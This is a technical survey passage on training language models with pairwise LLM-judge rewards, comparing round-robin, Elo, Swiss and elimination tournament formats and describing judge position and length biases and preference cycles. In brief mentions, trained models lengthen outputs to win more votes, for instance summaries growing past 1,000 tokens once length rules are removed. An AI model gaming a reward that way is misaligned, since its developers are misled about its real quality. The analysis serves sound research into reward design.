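The trained model's accuracy rose steadily on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning, although its training used no reference answers. Unlike stories, however, such questions have right answers that a judge can try to work out. The experiment also did not compare Elo ratings with plain win rates. When the judge selected solutions to mathematics problems and the writer was not trained, it chose a correct solution 90.3 percent of the time with Elo ratings and 90.0 percent with a knockout tournament, which takes less computation.

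When ratings are fitted to votes, the best-fitting rating for a text that wins every vote is infinite, because a higher rating always makes its results more probable. Unbeaten texts are common when a single judge compares each pair of eight candidates once. Chess-style Elo updates after each match keep the ratings finite, but they then depend on the order of the matches and on how far each result moves them.

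### Ranks and min-max scaling

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, discard the sizes of the rewards and keep only their order. The best text in a group gets an advantage of 2 and the worst gets −2, with the others evenly spaced between them:

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

where ρ_i is the text's rank. They developed this for pointwise reward models, which learn from comparisons and so tend to be better at ordering texts than at measuring how far apart they are.

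Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on groups of eight texts, using either ranks or ordinary GRPO. GPT-5 then compared texts from the two kinds of models after equal numbers of training steps. The largest rank-trained model won 52 to 61 percent of the comparisons on summaries and 46 to 59 percent on chat. Training with ranks also reached ordinary GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

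Larger updates may explain part of that speed. In a group of eight, the rank-based advantages are spread about 31 percent more widely than GRPO's, and Choi and colleagues report one learning rate for their runs. By the end of training, the smaller models had win rates between 49 and 58 percent.

Converting scores to ranks would probably help less with a tournament than with a reward model. If a judge orders eight texts without contradictions, their win rates are already evenly spaced, and the conversion only multiplies every advantage by 1.31. With vote shares, the conversion can lose useful information, because adjacent texts with shares of 0.51 and 0.49 end up as far apart as adjacent texts with shares of 0.9 and 0.6.

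Min-max scaling gives the best text in a group a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0, and spaces the others proportionally between them. Vote shares of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 become 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. This has no effect under GRPO, which cancels any stretching or shifting of a group's rewards. The scaling matters only if the developer adds something else to the reward, such as a length penalty, because it then sets how much the jury's votes can count relative to that penalty.

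### SERL: a model rewarded by its own votes

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B on win rates that the model awarded to its own texts. The model writes four texts for each prompt, then compares every pair four times, twice in each order, which gives 24 verdicts per prompt. Ou and colleagues call the scoring Copeland's method, but their formula counts every verdict instead of the majority winner of each pair, so each text's reward is its share of the votes.

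They changed the vote count to discourage long texts. A win counts only if the two texts differ in length by less than about 20 percent, and it counts for more if the shorter text wins.

The judging is trained too. Each verdict gets a reward of +1 if it matches the overall ranking of the four texts, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if the two texts are tied. The average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6 during training, by which point about 80 percent of verdicts matched the ranking. This doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate, because a judge that always picked the text with more adjectives would match its own ranking every time. Even random verdicts would match a ranking made from them more than half the time.

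Ou and colleagues trained the model separately on news summaries, short story continuations and general questions. For summaries and stories, GPT-4o compared the trained model's outputs with the untrained model's on 300 prompts per task. It judged each pair in both orders, and a tie counted as half a win. After 48 training steps, the trained model's win rate was 64 percent for summaries and 61.5 percent for stories. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general questions, its length-corrected win rate rose from 52.4 to 59.9 percent.

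The story result is less impressive in detail, with 78 wins, 9 losses and 213 ties, and the trained model's stories were about 21 percent longer. SERL won 31 story comparisons, lost 28 and tied 241 against a model trained with Online-DPO, a simpler method in which the model writes only two texts per prompt and learns from its own choice between them. GPT-4o may also be an unreliable judge of fiction, since it gave the untrained 8-billion-parameter model a win rate of 81 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

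Ou and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. For summaries and stories, the table shows the reduced version's win rate against the full method, where 50 would mean that the missing part made no difference:

| Version | Summaries | Stories | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | – | – | 59.9 |
| No reward for judging | 45.3 | 44.7 | 54.5 |
| No reward for writing | 32.3 | 39.8 | 51.5 |
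| Every pair judged in one order only | 42.5 | 48.7 | 54.0 |

The reward for judging helped on all three tasks, so greater consistency seems to have made the votes more useful here, though it does not guarantee accuracy. When each pair appeared in only one order, the judge came to prefer whichever text came second. Without the length rules, summaries grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000 within a few iterations. A model that judges itself can evidently develop position and length biases quickly, and SERL depends on explicit rules to prevent them.

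### Why the average reward never rises

The average win rate in a full round-robin is always one half, so a chart of average reward during training is a flat line.

Such a chart can leave out large changes in benchmark scores. In results from Yang and colleagues, the score of the run with exhaustive pairwise comparison rose from 46.25 to 50.57 between the first and second passes through the training prompts, while that of one run with a smaller tournament fell from 52.28 to 47.81.

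Win rates against a fixed opponent can show progress. Every eight training steps, Ou and colleagues compared SERL's stories with those of the untrained model, and SERL's win rate rose from 49.8 percent at step 8 to 61.5 percent at step 48.

### Noise among equally good texts

If eight stories are equally good and the judge picks every winner at random, their win rates will typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 when the judge ranks eight stories without contradictions. GRPO rescales both groups to the same spread. In the random group, a story that wins six of its seven pairings therefore gets an advantage of about 1.9, which is more than the 1.53 that an unbeaten story gets in the consistently ranked group. Using ranks or min-max scaling has the same effect, because both also stretch every group to a fixed range.

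Vote shares can show that a jury sees no difference between texts, because random votes partly cancel out. If five independent jurors all vote at random, the vote shares have a standard deviation of only about 0.08, compared with 0.19 for majority win rates. The figure for majority win rates is the same for any odd number of jurors, because the majority of an odd number of coin flips is itself a coin flip. A developer who uses vote shares and skips GRPO's division by the standard deviation would therefore get smaller updates from groups in which the jurors cannot agree. The updates shrink only to the extent that the jurors err independently.

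Another remedy is to leave out texts with doubtful verdicts. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a method that matches each text with one random opponent from its group and judges the pair in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, neither text affects the update. This removes many near-random verdicts, but a judge can also consistently prefer a text for a trivial reason.

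### Dependence on the other texts in the group

A text's win rate also depends on the other texts in its group. Suppose the trained model writes four near-copies of D, the weakest text in the earlier example. The jurors rank the copies next to D and split their votes evenly among them.

| Text | Vote share, original group | Advantage | Vote share with four copies of D | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
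| A | 0.60 | +0.45 | 0.60 | +0.53 |
| B | 0.80 | +1.34 | 0.91 | +2.21 |
| C | 0.40 | −0.45 | 0.63 | +0.69 |
| D | 0.20 | −1.34 | 0.37 | −0.69 |

C gets 80 percent of the votes against each copy, so its vote share rises to 0.63. A gets 60 percent against every opponent, so its share stays at 0.60 and C overtakes it. No juror's verdict on A or C has changed, yet the update now makes texts like C more probable instead of less. Majority win rates keep A, B and C in order, but C's majority win rate still rises from 0.33 to 0.71, and the update again reinforces C.

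Near-copies are a realistic concern because one model writes the whole group. Over many groups, a text's average reward is its chance of beating what the model usually writes at that point in training. If the model mostly writes one kind of story, texts that beat that kind of story get higher rewards.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that rankings of finished models also depend on the opponent. They ranked 20 chat models by their win rates against one fixed opponent, then repeated this with each of the 20 models as the opponent. Only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank throughout.

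### Preference cycles

A judge may prefer text A to text B, B to C, and C to A. This is a preference cycle, and no ranking of the three texts agrees with all three verdicts.

Cycles can arise even when every juror is consistent. If one juror ranks three texts A, B, C, another B, C, A and another C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single model's repeated answers may similarly come from several orderings, each consistent on its own, and that a cycle appears only when someone pools the answers.

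A single verdict can also combine several criteria. A judge might choose between A and B on plot, between B and C on style, and between C and A on originality. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether separating the criteria reduces cycles. They had Qwen3-14B compare responses that a single model had written for 100 prompts, either with one overall verdict or separately for each item on a checklist. Cycles were frequent in large groups, and judging one item at a time reduced but did not eliminate them.

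Xu and colleagues measured how often cycles occur among answers from three different chat models, with every pair judged in both orders. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) did the same for long answers to questions:

| Judge | Share of triples that form a cycle | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
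| Llama 4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |

Three coin flips would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely better than chance. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that weaker judges produce more cycles.

GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate came from three models of similar ability. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that voting theorists have long known that cycles are common among nearly equal options, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that inconsistent verdicts are concentrated on close pairs. Most pairs in a training group may be close, because one model writes every text.

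Position bias causes many of the cycles. Having GPT-4-Turbo judge each pair in both orders, rather than in one random order, reduced them by 17 to 44 percent. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) kept only verdicts that stayed the same in both orders, and at most 1.7 percent of the remaining triples formed a cycle. The rate is low partly because this filter is most likely to remove close pairs. Xu and colleagues still found some cycles among the GPT-4-Turbo verdicts that didn't depend on order. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the model's position bias but increased the number of cycles, as did letting it declare ties.

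### What a round-robin does with a cycle

A round-robin gives the texts in a cycle equal win rates. If three texts beat one another in a circle, each wins once and loses once, so all three have a win rate of 0.5 and they give GRPO no training signal. If the best three of eight texts form a cycle and each beats the other five, all three have a win rate of 6/7. Equal win rates are reasonable when the evidence is contradictory. In a knockout tournament, the draw would decide which of the three came first.

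Eight texts contain 56 triples, so a rate of 5 percent means about three cycles per group. This is less serious than it sounds, because one surprising verdict can create several cycles. If a judge ranks eight texts consistently except that the last beats the first, that one verdict creates six cycles but changes only two win rates, each by 1/7.

Combining results from many prompts can also remove cycles. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles on individual prompts, but Xu and colleagues found none among the 20 models' average win rates. They then fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to a full round-robin among the models. These ratings had a 96.4 percent rank correlation with human voters' ranking, compared with 95.0 percent for win rates against one fixed opponent. The improvement is small and concerns the ranking of finished models, not rewards for individual texts.

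Cycles are more troublesome if they follow a pattern. For example, a judge might prefer lyrical stories to suspenseful ones, suspenseful stories to funny ones, and funny stories to lyrical ones. A model that mostly writes suspense then gets higher rewards for lyrical stories and shifts toward them. Once lyrical stories are common, funny ones win, and after that suspense wins again. The model could keep changing its style without getting better.

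### Strategies that no other beats on average

Game theory offers a different goal for such cases. In rock-paper-scissors every move loses to another move, but a player who chooses each one a third of the time breaks even against any opponent. A language model can play a mixed strategy of this kind because it samples its texts at random. Zhang and colleagues describe the goal as the strategy π that does best against its worst opponent π′:

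$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where P is the probability that the judge prefers a text from π to one from π′. The solution, called a von Neumann winner, wins at least half the time on average against every other strategy, and it exists even when preferences form cycles.

The von Neumann winner can differ sharply from the text with the highest win rate. Suppose that A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent of the time, and C beats A 60 percent of the time. The average win rates are 65 percent for A, 50 percent for C and 35 percent for B, so a round-robin reinforces A most. The von Neumann winner writes C two thirds of the time, and A and B one sixth of the time each. A's high win rate comes mostly from beating B, a weak text that a good opponent would seldom write, while C beats A. When one text beats every other by majority, as A does in the example with five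 jurors, the von Neumann winner always writes that text.

Zhang and colleagues note that self-play, in which a model's texts compete with one another, provably finds such a strategy when there is one criterion. Training on win rates within a group is close to self-play, so it may already move the model toward such a strategy. But such proofs usually concern an average over all versions of the model from training, while developers tend to keep the last one. The proofs also do not cover GRPO's rescaling of rewards within small groups.

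With several criteria, self-play is no longer sufficient, because the outcome depends on whether the model or its opponent chooses a strategy first. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a method called PROSPER. For each prompt, a judge compares texts from the trained model with texts from a frozen copy of the starting model on every item of a checklist. The program finds the item on which the trained model does worst, and rewards each text for beating the frozen model's texts on that item. Difficult opponents count for more. An opponent that the trained model beats with probability p has a weight proportional to

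$$e^{-p/\beta}$$

where β sets how strongly the difficult ones dominate. With a β of 0.2, an opponent that the model beats 40 percent of the time counts about seven times as much as one it beats 80 percent of the time.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way and tested it on two benchmarks of chat and instruction following, with GPT-5 mini as the judge:

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
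|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Pointwise checklist scores | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER with one overall verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER with all opponents weighted equally | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

Giving difficult opponents more weight added 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and about 4 on each version of AlpacaEval. Checklist items added 5 points on Arena-Hard but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on ordinary win rates within a group, so their results do not show how much harm cycles do to that simpler reward.

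## Choosing the tournament format

A round-robin among eight candidates has 28 pairs. If five jurors each read every pair in both orders, one prompt takes 280 judge calls. Using one candidate as an anchor and comparing the other seven with it takes 70 calls, and an elimination tournament with seeding takes 140. The gap widens in larger groups because the number of pairs in a round-robin grows roughly with the square of the group size, while the number of calls in the other two formats grows in proportion to it.

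### Dividing a budget among pairs, orders and jurors

A developer who can afford 56 calls per prompt could spend them in any of these ways:

| Comparisons | Orders each juror reads | Jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (round-robin) | Both | 1 |
| 28 (round-robin) | One, with the two jurors reading opposite orders | 2 |
| 14 (seeded elimination) | Both | 2 |
| 7 (anchor) | Both | 4 |

Asking the same judge the same question again adds little information. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged pairs of chatbot answers ten times each and gave the same verdict every time on 76 to 82 percent of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 92.5 percent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 14 percent of verdicts changed on a second run, while about one in four changed when a different model judged. If these rates also apply to equally good texts, two calls to one judge have a correlation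 of 0.72 and count as 1.16 effective votes, while one call to each of two judges counts as 1.33.

Judging each pair in both orders is more useful than repeating one order because it removes order bias, which repetition does not. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) used a few calls to forecast how often a vote over both orders would end in a tie. Forecasts from one order were off by 10.3 percentage points, regardless of the number of calls. With calls split between both orders, the error was 2.8 points for 8 calls and 1.4 for 32.

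However, the jurors do not all have to read both orders. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied a related bias, in which a judge's score depends on the order of the options on the rating scale. Averaging over random orders worked as well as balancing them exactly, and about three calls gave most of the benefit. A jury of three could therefore read each pair in randomly chosen orders without making extra calls.

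The second option in the table above looks better than the first. Two jurors that read opposite orders cancel a position bias they share, and they also reduce the effect of each other's individual biases. Changing the juror can affect the verdict more than changing the order. In *CodeHOI* (2026), where four models judged animations of hands holding objects, reversing the order changed 12 to 20 percent of a judge's preferences, but any two judges disagreed on 16 to 32 percent of pairs of animations.

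It is harder to say whether adding pairs is more useful than adding jurors. Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, simulated sports tournaments and found that having the same two players meet repeatedly is inefficient. More opponents average out random errors, but only a different juror can offset one who always prefers ornate prose, and a simulated match has no equivalent of that bias.

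A program can also leave out pairs at random. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) ranked 16 summaries of each document, which takes 240 comparisons if every pair is judged in both orders. With only 48 comparisons, averaging the judge's probabilities gave a rank correlation with human scores 3 to 4 points higher than counting wins, but with all 240 the difference was at most one point. Recording how close each verdict was therefore helps most when there are few comparisons.

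### How each format works

*ArenaRL* defines five formats, and in all of them the sum of the judge's scores from both orders decides each match.

In the round-robin, a program sorts the candidates by their share of wins.

In the anchor format, the trained model writes one candidate, the anchor, by always choosing the most probable next token. It writes the other seven with some randomness, and the judge compares each of them with the anchor. Each of the seven is ranked by its score in that comparison, and the anchor by its average score over all seven. The judge never compares two of the seven directly, so the ranking can easily miss small differences between them.

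A single-elimination tournament of eight texts takes only seven comparisons, but the result depends heavily on the draw. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, the second-best text has a 3 in 7 chance of meeting the best one before the final.

Seeding reduces this risk. The program first ranks the candidates with the anchor format and then arranges the draw so that the strongest meet late, with the first seed playing the eighth in the opening round. Candidates that survive longer rank higher, and average scores from earlier matches break ties between those that lose in the same round. Seeding takes seven comparisons and the elimination rounds take another seven.

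In double elimination, a candidate drops out only after its second defeat. Candidates that lose in the main draw move to a second draw, whose winner meets the winner of the main draw in the final. *ArenaRL* starts its double elimination from a random draw and uses about 14 comparisons, the same as for seeded elimination.

The Swiss system eliminates no one. In each round, candidates play opponents with the same record so far. Eight candidates play three rounds of four matches, after which one has three wins, three have two, three have one, and one has none. The program breaks ties using the Buchholz score, which is the total number of wins by a candidate's opponents.

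| Format | Comparisons, 8 candidates | Calls with both orders and 5 jurors | Comparisons, 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 7 | 70 | 15 |
| Single elimination, random draw | 7 | 70 | 15 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 120 | 32 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 140 | 30 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 140 | 30 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 280 | 120 |

*ArenaRL* then converts each candidate's final position into a reward. If the best candidate has rank 0 and the last has rank N − 1, the reward is

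$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

The rewards are always evenly spaced from 1 to 0, so the formats differ only in which candidate gets which reward.

### ArenaRL's comparison of the formats

*ArenaRL* trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each format in groups of eight and tested it on five kinds of travel planning. The first column of the table gives the average win rate against reference solutions. The other two columns separate one task, finding places near a given location, from the remaining four:

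| Training | All five tasks | Finding nearby places | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 16.4 | 29.7 | 13.1 |
| Anchor | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Swiss system | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Seeded single elimination | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| Round-robin | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

On the overall average, seeded elimination nearly matched the round-robin with half the comparisons. But almost all of the difference between formats comes from one task, finding nearby places. On the other four tasks, all the formats scored within 1.4 points of one another, and seeded elimination came last. Each task has only 50 test queries. The advantage over the anchor in finding nearby places is too large to dismiss as chance in the test queries, but each format was trained only once, so it is unclear whether the advantage would recur. The results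 support using a format with fewer comparisons more strongly than they support any particular format.

A format that needs fewer comparisons also allows larger groups. Seeded elimination among 16 candidates takes 30 comparisons, almost the same number as a round-robin among eight. It scored 41.8 percent in *ArenaRL*'s main experiment, well above the smaller round-robin's 32.9 percent. The trained model has to write twice as many candidates, though, so the format reduces only the work of judging.

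Sziklai and colleagues ranked the formats differently. In their simulations, the Swiss system was the most accurate, and seeding helped only slightly unless the organizer already knew the players' strengths unrealistically well. *ArenaRL* seeds candidates by comparing the texts themselves, and the scores from those matches can also break ties later. Its Swiss system used fewer comparisons and ranked candidates by their own wins and their opponents' wins, without using the judge's scores to break ties. With eight players and three rounds, even error-free matches guarantee only that the first and last places are correct (*The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system*, 2026), but GRPO also uses the six places in between.

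The Swiss system has done well in evaluations. *HumorRank* (2026) ranked nine models by their jokes and measured how closely different judges' rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical. Agreement was 0.889 with all 36 pairs per prompt, 0.861 with 12 pairs and 0.806 with 8. The same models came first, eighth and ninth each time. *PsychePass* (2026), which tests models as therapists, found that four Swiss rounds produced rankings very similar to those from a round-robin at about half the cost.

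*WATERFALL* (2026) used tournaments to choose among reward functions, with a model that judges images. At a late stage of training, a Swiss tournament picked the same top three as a round-robin and cost $8.48 instead of $15.40. A king-of-the-hill format, in which the current winner keeps meeting new challengers, cost $2.97 but picked a different winner at an earlier stage.

In the first Swiss round, nobody knows yet which candidates are similar. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) simulated schedules that began with random pairings and then switched to Swiss ones. An even split between the two worked best on average.

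### Tournament-GRPO

Yang and colleagues used repeated elimination tournaments as the reward for writing research reports. Their method, Tournament-GRPO, works as follows:

1. The trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, searches the web and writes eight reports on the same question.
2. A program shuffles the reports and divides them into pairs or into groups of four.
3. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reads each pair or group together with five to seven criteria written for that question. It picks one winner from a pair, or two from a group of four.
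4. Each winner gets one point and advances. The tournament ends when one report is left, or two if the judge reads four at a time.
5. The program repeats the whole tournament up to eight times, reshuffling the reports each time, and adds up the points.
6. Min-max scaling turns the totals into rewards from 0 to 1. A report in the required format gets another point, and GRPO then computes the advantages.

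One tournament takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls with pairs and 2 + 1 = 3 with groups of four, though each call then covers twice as much text. The judge runs at a temperature of zero, so it gives its most probable answer, and repeating a tournament adds information mainly by producing new matches and new orders.

The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of report writing, after the first and second passes through the training prompts (600 and 1,100 steps). The untrained model scored 32.13.

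| Reward | Calls per prompt | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pointwise method at that stage | – | 42.79 | 50.71 |
| Exhaustive pairwise comparison | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Pairs, 1 tournament | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Pairs, 2 tournaments | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Pairs, 3 tournaments | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Pairs, 4 tournaments | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| Pairs, 8 tournaments | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
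| Fours, 1 tournament | 3 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| Fours, 2 tournaments | 6 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| Fours, 3 tournaments | 9 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| Fours, 4 tournaments | 12 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| Fours, 8 tournaments | 24 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

After the first pass, three tournaments among pairs scored 6.03 points higher than exhaustive comparison and used a quarter fewer calls. They also reduced training time from 88.59 hours to 67.77.

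The number of calls explains only part of the training time. One tournament per prompt took 59.65 hours and four took 73.05, so each extra call per prompt added about 38 minutes. Exhaustive comparison used the same 28 calls per prompt as four tournaments but took 88.59 hours, while the pointwise runs averaged 11.48 hours. Differences in report length or in how well the calls ran in parallel might explain the rest.

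### How a knockout changes the reward

Tournament-GRPO saves comparisons, but its points also reward the best text differently from a win rate. If the judge ranks eight texts without contradictions, the best text wins all three of its matches in every tournament of pairs. Over many tournaments, the second-best averages only 1.43 wins because it often meets the best text early. When the same eight texts compete in groups of four, the top two always advance and earn the same points.

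The resulting advantages are:

| Place | Round-robin | Repeated tournaments, pairs | Repeated tournaments, fours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 2.32 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.61 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.46 | −0.49 |
| 6 | −0.65 | −0.64 | −0.78 |
| 7 | −1.09 | −0.80 | −0.97 |
| 8 | −1.53 | −0.96 | −0.97 |

Repeated tournaments among pairs reinforce the best text almost four times as strongly as the second-best and discourage the worst less than a round-robin does. This could help if the best of eight reports is much better than the rest, but it also makes the update depend more on the judge's choice of winner. Yang and colleagues did not train on round-robin results rescaled in the same way, so the gain could come from the shape of the reward rather than the tournament.

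### How solid the advantage over a round-robin is

The scores vary irregularly with the number of tournaments. With pairs, three tournaments gave the best result after the first pass and the worst after the second. With groups of four, two and four tournaments each scored about 50 after the first pass, but three scored 42.60. There is no obvious reason for three to do so much worse than both two and four, so chance differences between training runs probably explain much of the variation.

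Yang and colleagues suggest that clear-cut choices between two reports suit early training, when the reports differ widely, and that groups of four work better later. Their results do not follow this pattern closely. After the second pass, groups of four did better than pairs with one, two or eight tournaments, but worse with three or four.

The comparison also favors the tournaments because it sets the best of ten tournament settings against a single round-robin run. On average, the ten settings scored 47.1 after the first pass and 51.8 after the second, compared with 46.25 and 50.57 for round-robin. The average lead is therefore about one point, while the best setting led by about six.

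The setup may also have put the round-robin at a disadvantage. It used 28 calls for 28 pairs, so the judge read each pair in only one order. Yang and colleagues describe shuffling the reports for the tournaments but not for the round-robin. If the order followed the reports' numbering, the first report came first in all seven of its pairings and the last report came second in all seven, and position bias would have distorted the rewards. The tournaments had some protection from this bias because repeated shuffling varies the order.

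The main evaluation used the same model as the training judge. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B, score the reports from the first checkpoint:

| Reward | Training judge's score | Other judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive pairwise comparison | 46.25 | 35.32 |
| Pairs, 1 tournament | 42.40 | 38.90 |
| Pairs, 2 tournaments | 51.01 | 41.45 |
| Pairs, 3 tournaments | 52.28 | 38.83 |
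| Pairs, 4 tournaments | 46.33 | 42.71 |

With the new judge, every tournament setting beat exhaustive comparison, so the advantage does not depend on the training judge's preferences. However, the two judges come from the same model family and could share some preferences. The three-tournament setting fell from first to last among the four tournament settings.

The scores in the right-hand column are averages over three evaluations, with standard deviations of at most 0.09, so the evaluation was stable. But most of Yang and colleagues' results come from a single training run, and repeating the evaluation doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the models were trained again.

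Tournaments with groups of four also beat two pointwise versions of GRPO in two other experiments, one where the trained model had only 3 billion parameters and one where Qwen3-30B was the training judge. Neither experiment included a round-robin. On HealthBench-Professional, a test with medical questions, the round-robin scored 51.69 and beat three of the four tournament settings. The fourth, which used two tournaments, scored 52.54.

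### Choosing opponents while the texts arrive

In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of comparisons without eliminating any candidates. The judge compares each new text with three finished ones: the current best, the current worst and the one in the middle. In a group of eight, the second text has one possible opponent, the third has two, and the remaining five have three each, which makes 18 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The judge can also start before the last text is finished.

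Zhou and colleagues fit Bradley-Terry ratings instead of using raw win rates because the texts face different opponents. They add a penalty to keep an unbeaten text's rating finite. The judge sees each pair in one order, chosen at random.

Xu and colleagues used a related method to rank finished models. It adds models one at a time, and the number of matches each new model plays grows only with the logarithm of the number already ranked.

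Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science problems with known answers. They held a tournament only when all eight solutions to a problem were right or all were wrong, because a correctness check gives GRPO no training signal in those cases. Averaged over six benchmarks, the model trained with three live opponents scored 53.9, and the one trained with a full round-robin scored 53.5. The round-robin did better on two of the six. It is fair to call the two formats tied, and the live one used 36 percent fewer calls.

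Making fewer calls did not speed up training in this case. An average training step took 25 percent longer than with the round-robin, perhaps because the model wrote longer solutions. It is also unclear how well the result applies to fiction, where the judge cannot look for a logical gap. If the judge wrongly places a text at the top early on, every later text is compared with it until the ranking changes. A round-robin does not depend on the order in which texts arrive. For stories, every group would need a tournament, whereas Zhou and colleagues used one for only 43 percent of their groups.

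### A fixed set of reference texts

Opponents can also come from outside the group. *Tournament Style RL*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a small set of reference answers of varying quality, which the researchers collect and rank before training. Each new answer is compared with every reference, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This worked better than existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons.

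Comparing each of eight candidates with four references takes 32 comparisons, slightly more than the 28 in a round-robin. With 16 candidates, it takes 64 comparisons instead of 120. The bigger advantage is that scores are more stable, because near-copies of a weak text can no longer raise another text's score. The average reward can also show whether the model is improving.

The disadvantage of comparing candidates with references is that the rewards are coarser. Four references allow only five different win rates, so some of the eight candidates must tie even if one is clearly better. Once all the trained model's candidates beat every reference, their rewards are equal and give GRPO no training signal. A round-robin still separates the candidates at that stage because it compares them with each other.

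*Writing-RL* (2025) observed these limits when training on long texts. Nearly every candidate soon beat the weak references, and progress stopped. Very strong references led to so few early wins that training became unstable. A reference set of varied quality, as in *Tournament Style RL*, should delay both problems.

A fixed opponent can still be better than none. In *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains models for empathetic conversation, the same reward model either scored each response alone or estimated its chance of beating a good reference response. Training worked better with the reference. The researchers suggest that a reference makes it harder to gain reward just by writing extremely long responses.

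### Opponents matched by Elo rating

In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) replaced weaker opponents with stronger ones as the model improved. They trained Qwen2.5-7B against stored answers from three other models, with Qwen3-14B as the judge. For each prompt, a program drew one opponent, and the judge compared each of the model's candidate answers with that opponent's answer. A win earned 1 and a loss 0. A candidate also got 0 if it was more than 300 words longer than the opponent's answer.

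The trained model and its opponents have Elo ratings, and the program prefers opponents with ratings close to the trained model's. If R is the trained model's rating and R_k is an opponent's, the chance of drawing that opponent is proportional to

$$e^{-|R-R_k|/T}$$

where T sets how strict the matching is. The trained model starts at 1350 and the opponents at 1400, 1700 and 2000. With a T of 200, the program therefore draws them about 79, 18 and 4 percent of the time at first. As the trained model's rating rises, it meets the stronger opponents more often.

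Close matches matter because GRPO needs both wins and losses among a prompt's candidates. If each of eight candidates independently has a 90 percent chance of winning, all eight win on 43 percent of prompts, and the model learns nothing from those prompts. With an even chance, all eight get the same result on less than 1 percent of prompts.

When each candidate faces one stronger opponent, eight candidates need only eight comparisons, and the opponents can demonstrate qualities that none of the candidates has. But the reward doesn't distinguish between winners, and a single mistaken verdict changes a candidate's reward from 0 to 1. In a round-robin, the same mistake would change its win rate by only 1/7. On creative writing, when experts rated two texts one point apart on a five-point scale, the judge preferred the higher-rated one only 55 percent of the time.

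After 500 training steps, the results were:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Corrected for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.35 | 33.59 | 7.84 |
| Pointwise reward model | 49.01 | 37.41 | 7.79 |
| Always against Qwen2.5-14B | 48.20 | 35.84 | 7.99 |
| Always against Qwen2.5-32B | 51.18 | 35.55 | 7.89 |
| Always against Qwen3-8B | 46.46 | 34.26 | 7.86 |
| Opponents matched by Elo | 51.18 | 38.03 | 7.82 |

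Matching by Elo tied with the best fixed opponent on AlpacaEval and beat it by about 2 points after correction for length. It beat the pointwise reward model by only 0.6 points on the length-corrected score, and it did slightly worse than the untrained model on MT-Bench. Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with a round-robin among the candidates.

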